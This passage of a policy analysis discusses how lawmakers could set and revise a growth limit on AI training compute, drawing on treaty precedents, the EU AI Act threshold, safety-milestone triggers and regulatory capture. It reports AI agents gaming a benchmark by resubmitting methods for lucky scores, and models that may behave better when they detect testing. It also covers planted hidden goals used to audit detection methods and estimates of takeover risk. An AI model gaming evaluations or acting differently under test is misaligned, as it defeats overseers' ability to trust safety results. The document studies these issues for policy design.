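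Congress would have to define catastrophic harm in the statute and expressly instruct the Secretary to define training compute by rule and update that definition as methods change. It could also list what the Secretary must consider, such as test results, algorithmic progress and the state of frontier AI in China. A list alone would be a poor substitute for the standard, because an official could justify almost any growth limit by giving more weight to one item.

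A hostile court might strike down the Secretary's power to choose the growth factor even if the act is well worded, so the act should also contain a fixed factor that would then apply. Congress's 1985 deficit law similarly included a replacement procedure in case the courts rejected the main one, and Congress needed it within seven months.

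## How should the rate be revised, and how quickly?

Somebody will eventually want to change the limit, whether the law contains a single growth factor or a range. Training runs will keep growing while regulators gather evidence, reach a decision and give developers notice. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run becomes about 9.5 times as large during an 18-month procedure, compared with about twice as large under an annual growth factor of 1.58.

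The growth during a delay of T years is g^T, where g is the annual growth factor that applies while everyone waits.

| Length of the procedure | No limit, 4.5-fold growth a year | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.13 times | 1.06 times | 1.04 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 18 months | 9.5 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 years | 91 times | 8 times | 3.9 times |

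Delay raises the ceiling most when no limit exists yet. Suppose a government chooses an annual growth factor of 1.58 but takes 18 months to apply it, and then sets the starting point at the largest training run to date. The ceiling would be 4.8 times as high as if the limit had started at once, and the government would have to freeze it for almost three and a half years to undo the difference. If a factor of 2 already applied and the government took 18 months to lower it to 1.58, the ceiling would be only 1.4 times as high as if the change had been immediate, and a nine-month freeze would correct it. An imperfect limit that starts soon and can be revised may therefore do more good than a carefully chosen one that starts late.

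Better algorithms make delays in revising the rate more serious. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the effective scale of training grows eightfold in 18 months, even if compute growth is limited to a factor of 1.58 a year.

### Changing a treaty limit without ratification

The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for changes. Members can make an "adjustment" to the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, and a country that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

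Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed both an adjustment and an amendment in Copenhagen on November 25, 1992. The adjustment moved the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996 and took effect ten months later. The amendment, which covered more chemicals and needed ratification, took nearly 19 months to enter into force. A compute treaty could likewise let members adjust the growth factor quickly but require ratification for bigger changes, such as a limit on the compute used to run models.

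The ozone treaty had an easier task, though. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and members were mostly speeding up a phase-out they had already accepted. Members have always adjusted the schedule by consensus, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey after losing a vote. The double majority would also change little for compute. If the United States and China formed one of the two groups, a majority of that group would require both, so each would keep its veto.

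The International Maritime Organization turned to tacit acceptance because too few governments formally accepted changes they had agreed. Six sets of changes to the 1960 convention on ship safety never took effect for this reason. Under the organization's main pollution treaty, two-thirds of the members voting can now adopt a technical change. The change takes effect after at least 16 months unless objections come from a third of the members or from members with half the world's merchant tonnage. A country that objects in time is exempt from the change. If a compute treaty used AI compute instead of tonnage, the United States could block any change alone.

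The whaling commission can act faster. It can change a catch limit with three-quarters of the votes cast, and the change takes effect after 90 days, or roughly twice that if a member objects. On July 23, 1982, it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling by setting catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, which exempted several of the countries the vote was meant to restrain. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds.

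Britain's carbon budgets show how a single country can revise a limit with independent advice. Each budget caps national greenhouse gas emissions for five years. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends a level. A minister then proposes one, and both houses of Parliament vote on it. A minister who departs from the advice must publish the reasons. The committee recommended the sixth budget in December 2020 and Parliament approved it by June 2021, twelve years before it was due to begin.

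A British government can change a carbon budget later only if circumstances have changed significantly, and it must ask the Climate Change Committee first. In 2011 ministers who thought the fourth budget too strict won a promise to review it in 2014. The committee found no significant change, and the government kept the budget. Such a rule is useful because it makes it harder for a government to relax a limit it has promised, although a later Parliament could still repeal the law.

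| Procedure | Who decides | Who can opt out | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | Nobody who stays in the treaty | Six months after notice; ten months in 1992–93 |
| Montreal amendment | Consensus or two-thirds, then national ratification | Any country that doesn't ratify | Nearly 19 months for the 1992 amendment |
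| Maritime tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of members voting | Any country that objects in time | At least 16 months |
| Whaling catch limit | Three-quarters of votes cast | Any country that objects in time | 90 days, or about twice that after an objection |
| UK carbon budget | Minister and both houses of Parliament | Nobody | About six months from advice to law |

The Montreal adjustment is the best of these models for revising a growth factor. It is fairly quick, and a member cannot opt out of the new number without leaving the treaty.

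### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The European Union already has a procedure for changing a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk", which gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art.

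Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new figure. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also take the power away from the Commission at any time.

So a change takes at most six months once the Commission adopts it, but the Commission hasn't adopted one. In January 2025 France asked it to update the threshold by August 2 of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). That July, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI models called for a higher threshold (MLex (2025), *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*). The Commission promised to brief member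 states on its plans in September (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online version of the law current to July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

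That is 18 months after the French request. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training run would become about 9.5 times as large in that time. The legal procedure did not cause the delay. "When necessary" sets no deadline, so the Commission could wait without formally deciding anything.

It also had conflicting advice about what the threshold was for. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. In October 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates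 up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, which is far too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing.

Erben and colleagues recognise arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Two reasons to raise it are that a regulator can test only so many models and that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

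They describe three ways to keep the number current. A regulator could tie it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. It could also review the number at fixed intervals, or appoint a permanent expert body to watch developments and change it when necessary. They lean towards the permanent body, and also suggest reviews twice a year. The European Commission's existing panel of 60 independent experts could contribute, since it advises on how to classify models.

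Tying the number to the largest training run works for a reporting threshold but not for a growth limit, because the limit would rise with whichever developer was growing fastest and so would restrain nobody.

In October 2026 Americans had a similar argument over Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. On October 17, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether that was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" eventually. On November 30 he argued that the costs would fall hardest on small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could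 Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the bill was too weak, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill didn't try to limit growth. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's ideas about pacing were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

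Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, since Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. But models near the threshold could still be harmful. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a 10^25 FLOP run in late 2026 achieves as much as a run 16 times larger did in late 2023. Whether to raise the threshold depends on whether its purpose is to find the leading developers or every model with a certain level of ability.

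An out-of-date reporting threshold burdens too many developers, but failing to update a growth factor could allow a training run that nobody should have permitted.

### What happens if nobody decides

The EU's experience suggests the law should specify a default rate, the growth factor that applies when the rate-setter fails to decide. Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP and two years pass without a decision. If the old factor of 2 a year continues, the ceiling rises to 4 × 10^27. If the default is a freeze, it stays at 10^27. If the limit lapses and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers could reach about 2 × 10^28.

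The default also affects what the parties agree to, because each compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose two governments each have a veto. One wants a factor of 1.3, the other wants 3, and each judges an offer by its distance from the factor that government wants.

| Default rate | Factors they might agree on |
|---|---|
| 1 (a freeze) | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
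| 2 | No change from 2 |
| 4.5 (the limit lapses) | 1.5 to 3 |

A default of 2 produces deadlock, since any change makes one government worse off. A default of 1.2 gets the cautious government close to what it wants. A freeze as the default is slightly worse for it than 1.2, because it also dislikes a freeze and would accept a rate as high as 1.6 to avoid one. If the default is for the limit to lapse, both governments have a reason to settle, but failing to agree would be much more dangerous. Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, a cautious government should probably ask for a default a little below its preferred rate rather than the harshest one available.

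A harsh default can also drive members out. The whaling commission promised in 1982 to reconsider its zero catch limits by 1990, but changing them required a three-quarters majority, so they stayed at zero. In September 2018 Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the convention the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The maritime organization used a milder default for sulphur in ships' fuel. In 2008 members agreed to lower the limit to 0.5% in 2020. A review could postpone this to 2025, but only if members decided that ships would not be able to comply, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted more time. Members confirmed the 2020 date in October 2016. A compute law could similarly schedule a lower growth factor in advance and let the rate-setter keep the higher one only if it published evidence that the higher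 one was safe.

### Should it be easier to tighten the limit than to loosen it?

The main argument for making the limit easier to tighten than to loosen is that the harm from a lenient limit is harder to reverse. If the limit is too strict for six months, developers can train the larger model later, but if it is too lenient, somebody may train a dangerous model, and lowering the limit afterwards won't undo that. Developers also have the money and motive to collect evidence for faster growth, while few people are paid to collect evidence against it.

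The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of an ozone-depleting chemical if the members of the Montreal Protocol speed up theirs, but it does not require the agency to slow down if they do. Congress could write the same one-way link into a compute law. A lower international growth factor would then apply to American developers without a new act of Congress, while a higher one would need separate approval.

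Making a cut hard to reverse has a drawback, because officials may become reluctant to make one. Suppose a warning has a probability p of being real. A cut would prevent damage of L if the warning is real. If it is false, the cut costs c for each of the m months before anyone can undo it. The cut is worth making if

p > cm / (L + cm)

Suppose L is 60 times c. If officials can reverse the cut after three months, they should act on a warning that has a 5% chance of being real. If they have to wait a year, they should act only when that chance is above about 17%. Requiring the longer wait, even if it is meant to encourage caution, could therefore make the rate-setter slower to respond to weak but worrying evidence.

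Under a treaty, letting one government tighten the limit for both would also invite abuse. A country whose largest training run was far below a common ceiling would lose nothing from a cut, but its rival would have to stop increasing the size of its runs. The country that was behind could demand cuts until it caught up.

### Emergency cuts that expire

Temporary cuts avoid much of this problem. Officials can act on uncertain evidence because an unnecessary cut will expire. A government can also tolerate a decision it dislikes if it knows the date when its consent will be needed.

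Under American drug law, the attorney general can put a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, after 30 days' notice, if it poses an imminent hazard. The controls can last one more year while the government completes the ordinary procedure, and then they lapse. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it was issued.

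The 30 days in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues look very short by comparison. An emergency cut should last at least as long as the ordinary procedure for confirming it, or it will expire before officials can confirm it. Under a procedure like the EU's, it would need to last about six months. The law should also stop the rate-setter from repeatedly reissuing the same cut, since a temporary power could otherwise become permanent. Article 97 gives the EU no emergency procedure for changing its own threshold.

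Cutting the growth factor is much less disruptive than cutting the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP and the factor falls from 2 to 1.3. Every run that was legal before the cut is still legal. Next year's ceiling will be 1.3 × 10^27 instead of 2 × 10^27, so the cut affects only developers planning runs between those two sizes. If the danger comes from models that developers can already train, a lower growth factor won't reduce it, and the rate-setter has to lower the ceiling.

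In that case the law must also deal with runs in progress, which typically take two to six months according to Erben and colleagues. If the cut exempts them, developers will start large runs early whenever they expect a cut. If it covers them, a developer could lose months of expensive work. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer stop but let it keep the partly trained model in secure storage. If the cut expired, the developer could resume the run and would have lost only chip time.

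### Lobbying and investment

One drawback of frequent revision is that every review gives developers another chance to lobby, and the largest can afford permanent lobbying teams. Developers also control much of the evidence. Erben and colleagues warn that they might disclose results selectively to influence a threshold, or time their projects around the reviews. Under a growth allowance, for example, a developer might publish a reassuring safety test result just before a review and hold back a worrying one until afterwards.

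Setting the rate by formula leaves less to lobby about. The Federal Communications Commission's quarterly charge for telephone subsidies, for example, becomes final if the commission takes no action within 14 days of announcing it. The commission can move that fast because most of the work is arithmetic. A compute regulator could update the measure of algorithmic progress in its formula in much the same way, although developers would still dispute how to measure that progress.

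Investors want to know the limit well before they pay for a data centre. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the infrastructure for a run 3 to 12 months before training begins, and building a new site can take longer. They suggest publishing non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers could plan around them.

Reviews twice a year may be unnecessary once a growth allowance applies. Erben and colleagues proposed that interval when the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, so compute would roughly double between reviews. If growth were limited to a factor of 1.58 a year, the same increase would take about 20 months. An annual review would be frequent enough for compute, though algorithms and safety results could change faster.

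A rolling schedule would give investors more certainty. Suppose the law lets the rate-setter choose any annual growth factor from 1.4 to 1.8. If it decides each year's factor just before the year begins, a developer planning three years ahead knows only that the ceiling will be between 2.7 and 5.8 times its present level. If it has fixed the factor at 1.6 for the first two years, the range narrows to between 3.6 and 4.6 times.

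That certainty also slows correction. If new evidence showed that the factor should have been 1.4 all along, the ceiling would be about 30% too high after two years. That error is tolerable for most purposes, and the rate-setter could still use its emergency power if the evidence were alarming enough.

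## Should faster growth depend on safety research milestones?

Under a milestone trigger, the growth factor changes when a specified event occurs, even if the ordinary review is not yet due. Growth stays slow until developers show particular safety results, and each result raises the factor by a set amount. A serious incident lowers it again. This fits the argument in Amodei's September essay that companies should slow capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

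### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have already tried tying growth to safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments: if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

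Anthropic (2026) says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks.

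The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It may well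 have been right, but it had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to keep training.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told *TIME* that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

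Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it clearly leads in developing a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its rivals at that capability level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own argument matches theirs. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

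In November, Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, according to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay will last beyond January if the company is not satisfied with its progress, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the standard.

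This history is a good argument against relying on voluntary triggers, but a weaker one against legal triggers. Competition made Anthropic's promise hard to keep, and a rule that binds every developer would remove much of that pressure. The policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

A milestone rule would also reverse the burden of proof. Under its old policy, Anthropic could keep training larger models until one crossed a danger threshold, so growth could continue while it was unclear whether a model had crossed it, although the company says it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. A milestone rule would keep growth slow until somebody showed a safety result, even if the danger was uncertain.

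### A worked rule

Suppose the growth factor starts at 1.5 a year and rises by 0.25 for each milestone that the rate-setter certifies.

| What happens over four years | Factor in each year | Final ceiling, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| No milestones | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 5.1 |
| One milestone at the end of each year | 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.25 | 11.8 |
| One wrongly certified milestone after year one | 1.5, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 8.0 |
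| The same mistake, corrected a year later | 1.5, 1.75, 1.5, 1.5 | 5.9 |
| One milestone a year, then an incident that resets the factor after year three | 1.5, 1.75, 2, 1.5 | 7.9 |

One wrong certificate gives developers about 59% more compute than they should have had, because the higher factor applies in every later year. If the rate-setter notices after a year, the excess is only 17%, and a single year at a factor of 1.29 would remove it. The law could limit the excess by allowing only one year of faster growth per milestone. Developers would then have to show that the result still held for their newer models before they got another year.

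The rule also needs a maximum growth factor. Without one, meeting a milestone every year would raise the factor to 3.75 in the tenth year, and the ceiling would have risen about 10,000-fold. Progress on the hardest problems may be much slower than one milestone a year. Lifland does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If the milestones were demanding and Lifland is right, growth would stay at the base factor for a long time.

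Lawmakers would have to decide whether reaching a milestone raises the limit for every developer or only for the one that reached it. If it raises everyone's, the developer that paid for the research gains no advantage over its rivals, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. If it raises only the successful developer's, the incentive to do the research is strong, but that developer could pull ahead of the rest, and developers would no longer share one limit. One compromise is to make the developer publish its method, give it a few months at the higher limit, and then raise the limit for any rival that shows the method works on its own models.

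A developer that expects to lose permitted growth after reporting a dangerous failure has a reason to hide it. If one developer's failure slowed everyone, the others would also have a reason to hide it. The penalty for concealment would therefore have to be much larger than the penalty for the incident. Minor failures that a developer found and reported itself should probably not reduce the growth factor.

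### Milestones based on tests

A test score is the easiest kind of milestone to check. The best evidence that developers could reach such milestones comes from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

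Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

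The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing results, which the humans could not, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

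These results are encouraging for safety, but they complicate a milestone rule. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, at about $4 per agent-hour. If a milestone were a score on a published benchmark, developers might reach it and trigger a higher growth factor within days of the law taking effect.

A developer could also pass a milestone by repeating the test until it got a lucky result. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score. A model with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries, so the law should limit the number of attempts and count the failures.

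### Why a good score may not carry over

An earlier experiment shows how a method can succeed on small models and fail on a large one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine AI agents studying how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Success was measured by how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents later closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only that method and used a simple measure, so the failure may be weak evidence about other methods.

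Anthropic says this is because the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using several benchmarks helped, but the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that frontier models usually go through.

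In a test of the approach nearer the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but it covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, and it was measured with the same audit that Sonnet 5 had optimised for.

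A frontier model may fail in ways that nobody has thought to measure, or that appear only after it has worked independently for days. It may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A rate-setter would therefore need secret tests as well as published ones, and would have to replace them often.

One promising milestone would test whether a developer can find flaws planted in models. An independent team could secretly train hidden goals into some models, mix them with normal ones, and ask the developer to identify the flawed models. The team would know the right answer, unlike in most alignment research. If the team planted 59 flaws and the developer found them all, the rate-setter could be 95% confident that the developer's method misses fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. Flaws that arise naturally might be harder to find.

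### Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for offshore oil platforms. An AI safety case might combine test results with monitoring and limits on what a model can do. Anthropic's policy has moved toward this approach. The company found that listing controls for future models was too rigid, so it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument", for example that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

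A safety case can draw on far more evidence than a test score, but somebody has to judge it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a safety assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no person or AI intends to deceive. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence. When AI systems trained on human approval do the research, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

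They also worry that several pieces of evidence may share the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and each of five tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Safe models always pass. If the tests fail independently and the model passes all five, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1 in 28,000. If all five tests miss the same dangerous models, it drops only to about 1 in 46. In that case, a safety case that treated the tests as independent would understate the danger by a factor of about 600, even if it reported every result accurately.

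*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. The scores yielded 92 pairs in which one researcher had confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance.

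The human figure comes from the clearest cases. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and agreement on their most confident judgements reached 68% after discussion. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Assessors of a safety case would probably disagree for the same reasons.

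The study used so few pairs that each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, whereas assessors of a safety case would have weeks. Picking the more promising proposal is also a different task from deciding whether a finished result is sound.

Even so, errors could accumulate. If only one in four claimed milestones were real, and assessors judged each claim correctly 77% of the time, about 47% of the milestones they accepted would be false.

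| Who certifies | Certified milestones that are false | Real milestones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors who are right 60% of the time | 67% | 40% |
| Assessors who are right 77% of the time | 47% | 23% |
| Two independent panels, each right 77% of the time, who must both agree | 21% | 41% |

The second panel cuts the share of false certificates by more than half but rejects many more real results. That may be acceptable, because a developer can improve its evidence and apply again, while a false certificate immediately allows larger training runs. But if both panels relied on the same AI model to read the evidence, their errors would no longer be independent.

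### A limit on monthly risk

The rate-setter could also use an estimate of the risk itself, as the AI Futures Project would prefer. Several outside organisations would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the existential risk from its work over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The 1% figure comes from the group's illustrative target of about 40% for total takeover risk. It assumes three frontier companies and a full-speed transition of 18 months from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If each of the three companies ran a 1% risk each month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%.

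But a slowdown would make the transition longer. If the three companies stayed at the limit for three years, the total risk would be 66%. Six companies would reach the same total in 18 months. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as the transition lengthens or more companies join. A limit on total risk over the whole period would not reward companies for finishing quickly.

The big advantage of a risk limit over a compute ceiling is that it gives developers more reason to reduce risk. The group gives the example of an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. Under a plain FLOP ceiling, a developer that chose it would give up the equivalent of almost six years of growth at a factor of 1.5 a year. Under a risk limit, the safer algorithm could let the developer move faster. The developer would also have a reason to withdraw a misaligned model and to plan for a training run that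 produced a more capable model than expected.

The group has serious doubts about its own proposal. It would need competent assessors, and companies would press them to report low numbers. A risk report by METR, which evaluates AI models, gives no numerical estimates. It is hard even to define the moment when a takeover becomes irreversible. A monthly limit might also fail to account for research that produces results only years later, and a poorly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

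Experience would do little to correct the estimates. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1% per company per month, three companies would have a 70% chance of getting through a year without one. If it were 3%, three times the limit, they would still have a 33% chance. A year without a catastrophe would therefore barely help a regulator tell which risk was the true one.

### What triggers are good for

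The best argument for triggers is that they reward work that competition discourages. Anthropic says its old policy made employees treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. A growth factor that depended on safety results would give every developer a commercial reason to fund safety research. If AI agents can reduce a failure within days once someone can measure it, the most valuable milestones would be for finding new failures and building reliable tests for them.

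Triggers also make revision more predictable. A developer planning a data centre would know what evidence could raise the limit, and a regulator would find it harder to loosen the limit just because companies asked. Like the nine-month rule for AI research, a trigger could win support from people with different forecasts, because those who think alignment is easy would expect the milestones to come quickly.

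Developers might put their effort into whatever earns a certificate. A researcher working on a problem with no agreed measure of progress might have to switch to a problem that could raise next year's ceiling. Milestones that covered several kinds of research would reduce this risk but give assessors more to judge.

Tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety. In the example of the five tests, a single failure shows that the model is dangerous, but five passes may still leave a 1 in 46 chance that it is. The law should therefore lower the growth factor automatically after a confirmed failure, but require both a milestone and the rate-setter's approval to raise it. Developers would lose some predictability because a certificate would no longer guarantee faster growth, but one mistaken certificate could not raise the growth factor by itself.

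## How could the body stay independent of the developers it regulates?

If a regulator's approval can raise the growth factor, that approval is worth billions of dollars to a handful of companies. They will try to influence the regulator, and they may succeed without breaking any law. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, often involves no bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe they are still protecting the public.

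### Money, information and outlook

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a few companies gain a great deal from it while millions of people share the cost and barely notice. One of his tests used a numerical limit, the maximum weight that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

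A growth factor would attract the same kind of pressure. Even a small increase, from 1.5 to 1.6, would make the ceiling 38% higher after five years. Developers could offer donations to the politicians who oversee the regulator and well-paid jobs to its staff. A leading developer might even lobby for a low factor if the baseline protected its lead over newer rivals.

Information gives developers a second kind of influence. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model a legislature, an agency and a company. The company knows how efficient it is, but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes finds proof of the company's efficiency, which it can report or hide but cannot forge. If the proof would lead to stricter terms for the company, the company will reward the agency for hiding it.

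Suppose hiding a piece of evidence is worth G to a developer. Only a fraction f of that value can reach the official, because the developer has to disguise the reward, perhaps as a future job. If s is what the official stands to lose by hiding the evidence, the official gains from hiding it when

f × G > s

For a growth allowance, the evidence an official could hide might be a measurement showing that algorithms are improving faster than the regulator had assumed. If hiding it is worth $500 million to a developer and 1% of that reaches the official, the official gains $5 million. No government will pay its staff enough to compete with that. It would do better to give several people the same evidence, so that no single official can hide it.

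Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without being rewarded for it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture and thinks it affected American bank regulators before the 2008 crisis. An official who talks mostly to AI developers may begin to see fivefold annual growth as normal and a limit of 1.58-fold as extreme. A regulator that hired mainly from safety campaigns could make the opposite mistake.

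*Law Proofing the Future* argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulator all make capture more likely. AI has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason not to have a central regulator. It also warns of capture by groups such as lawyers and teachers, whose economic interests AI threatens. Those groups would be a smaller problem for a body that only sets a growth factor, because that is a poor way to protect jobs.

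### Why developers would hide good results

Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it had a good year, so managers learned to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A compute limit would produce the same effect whenever better algorithms led the body to lower the growth factor.

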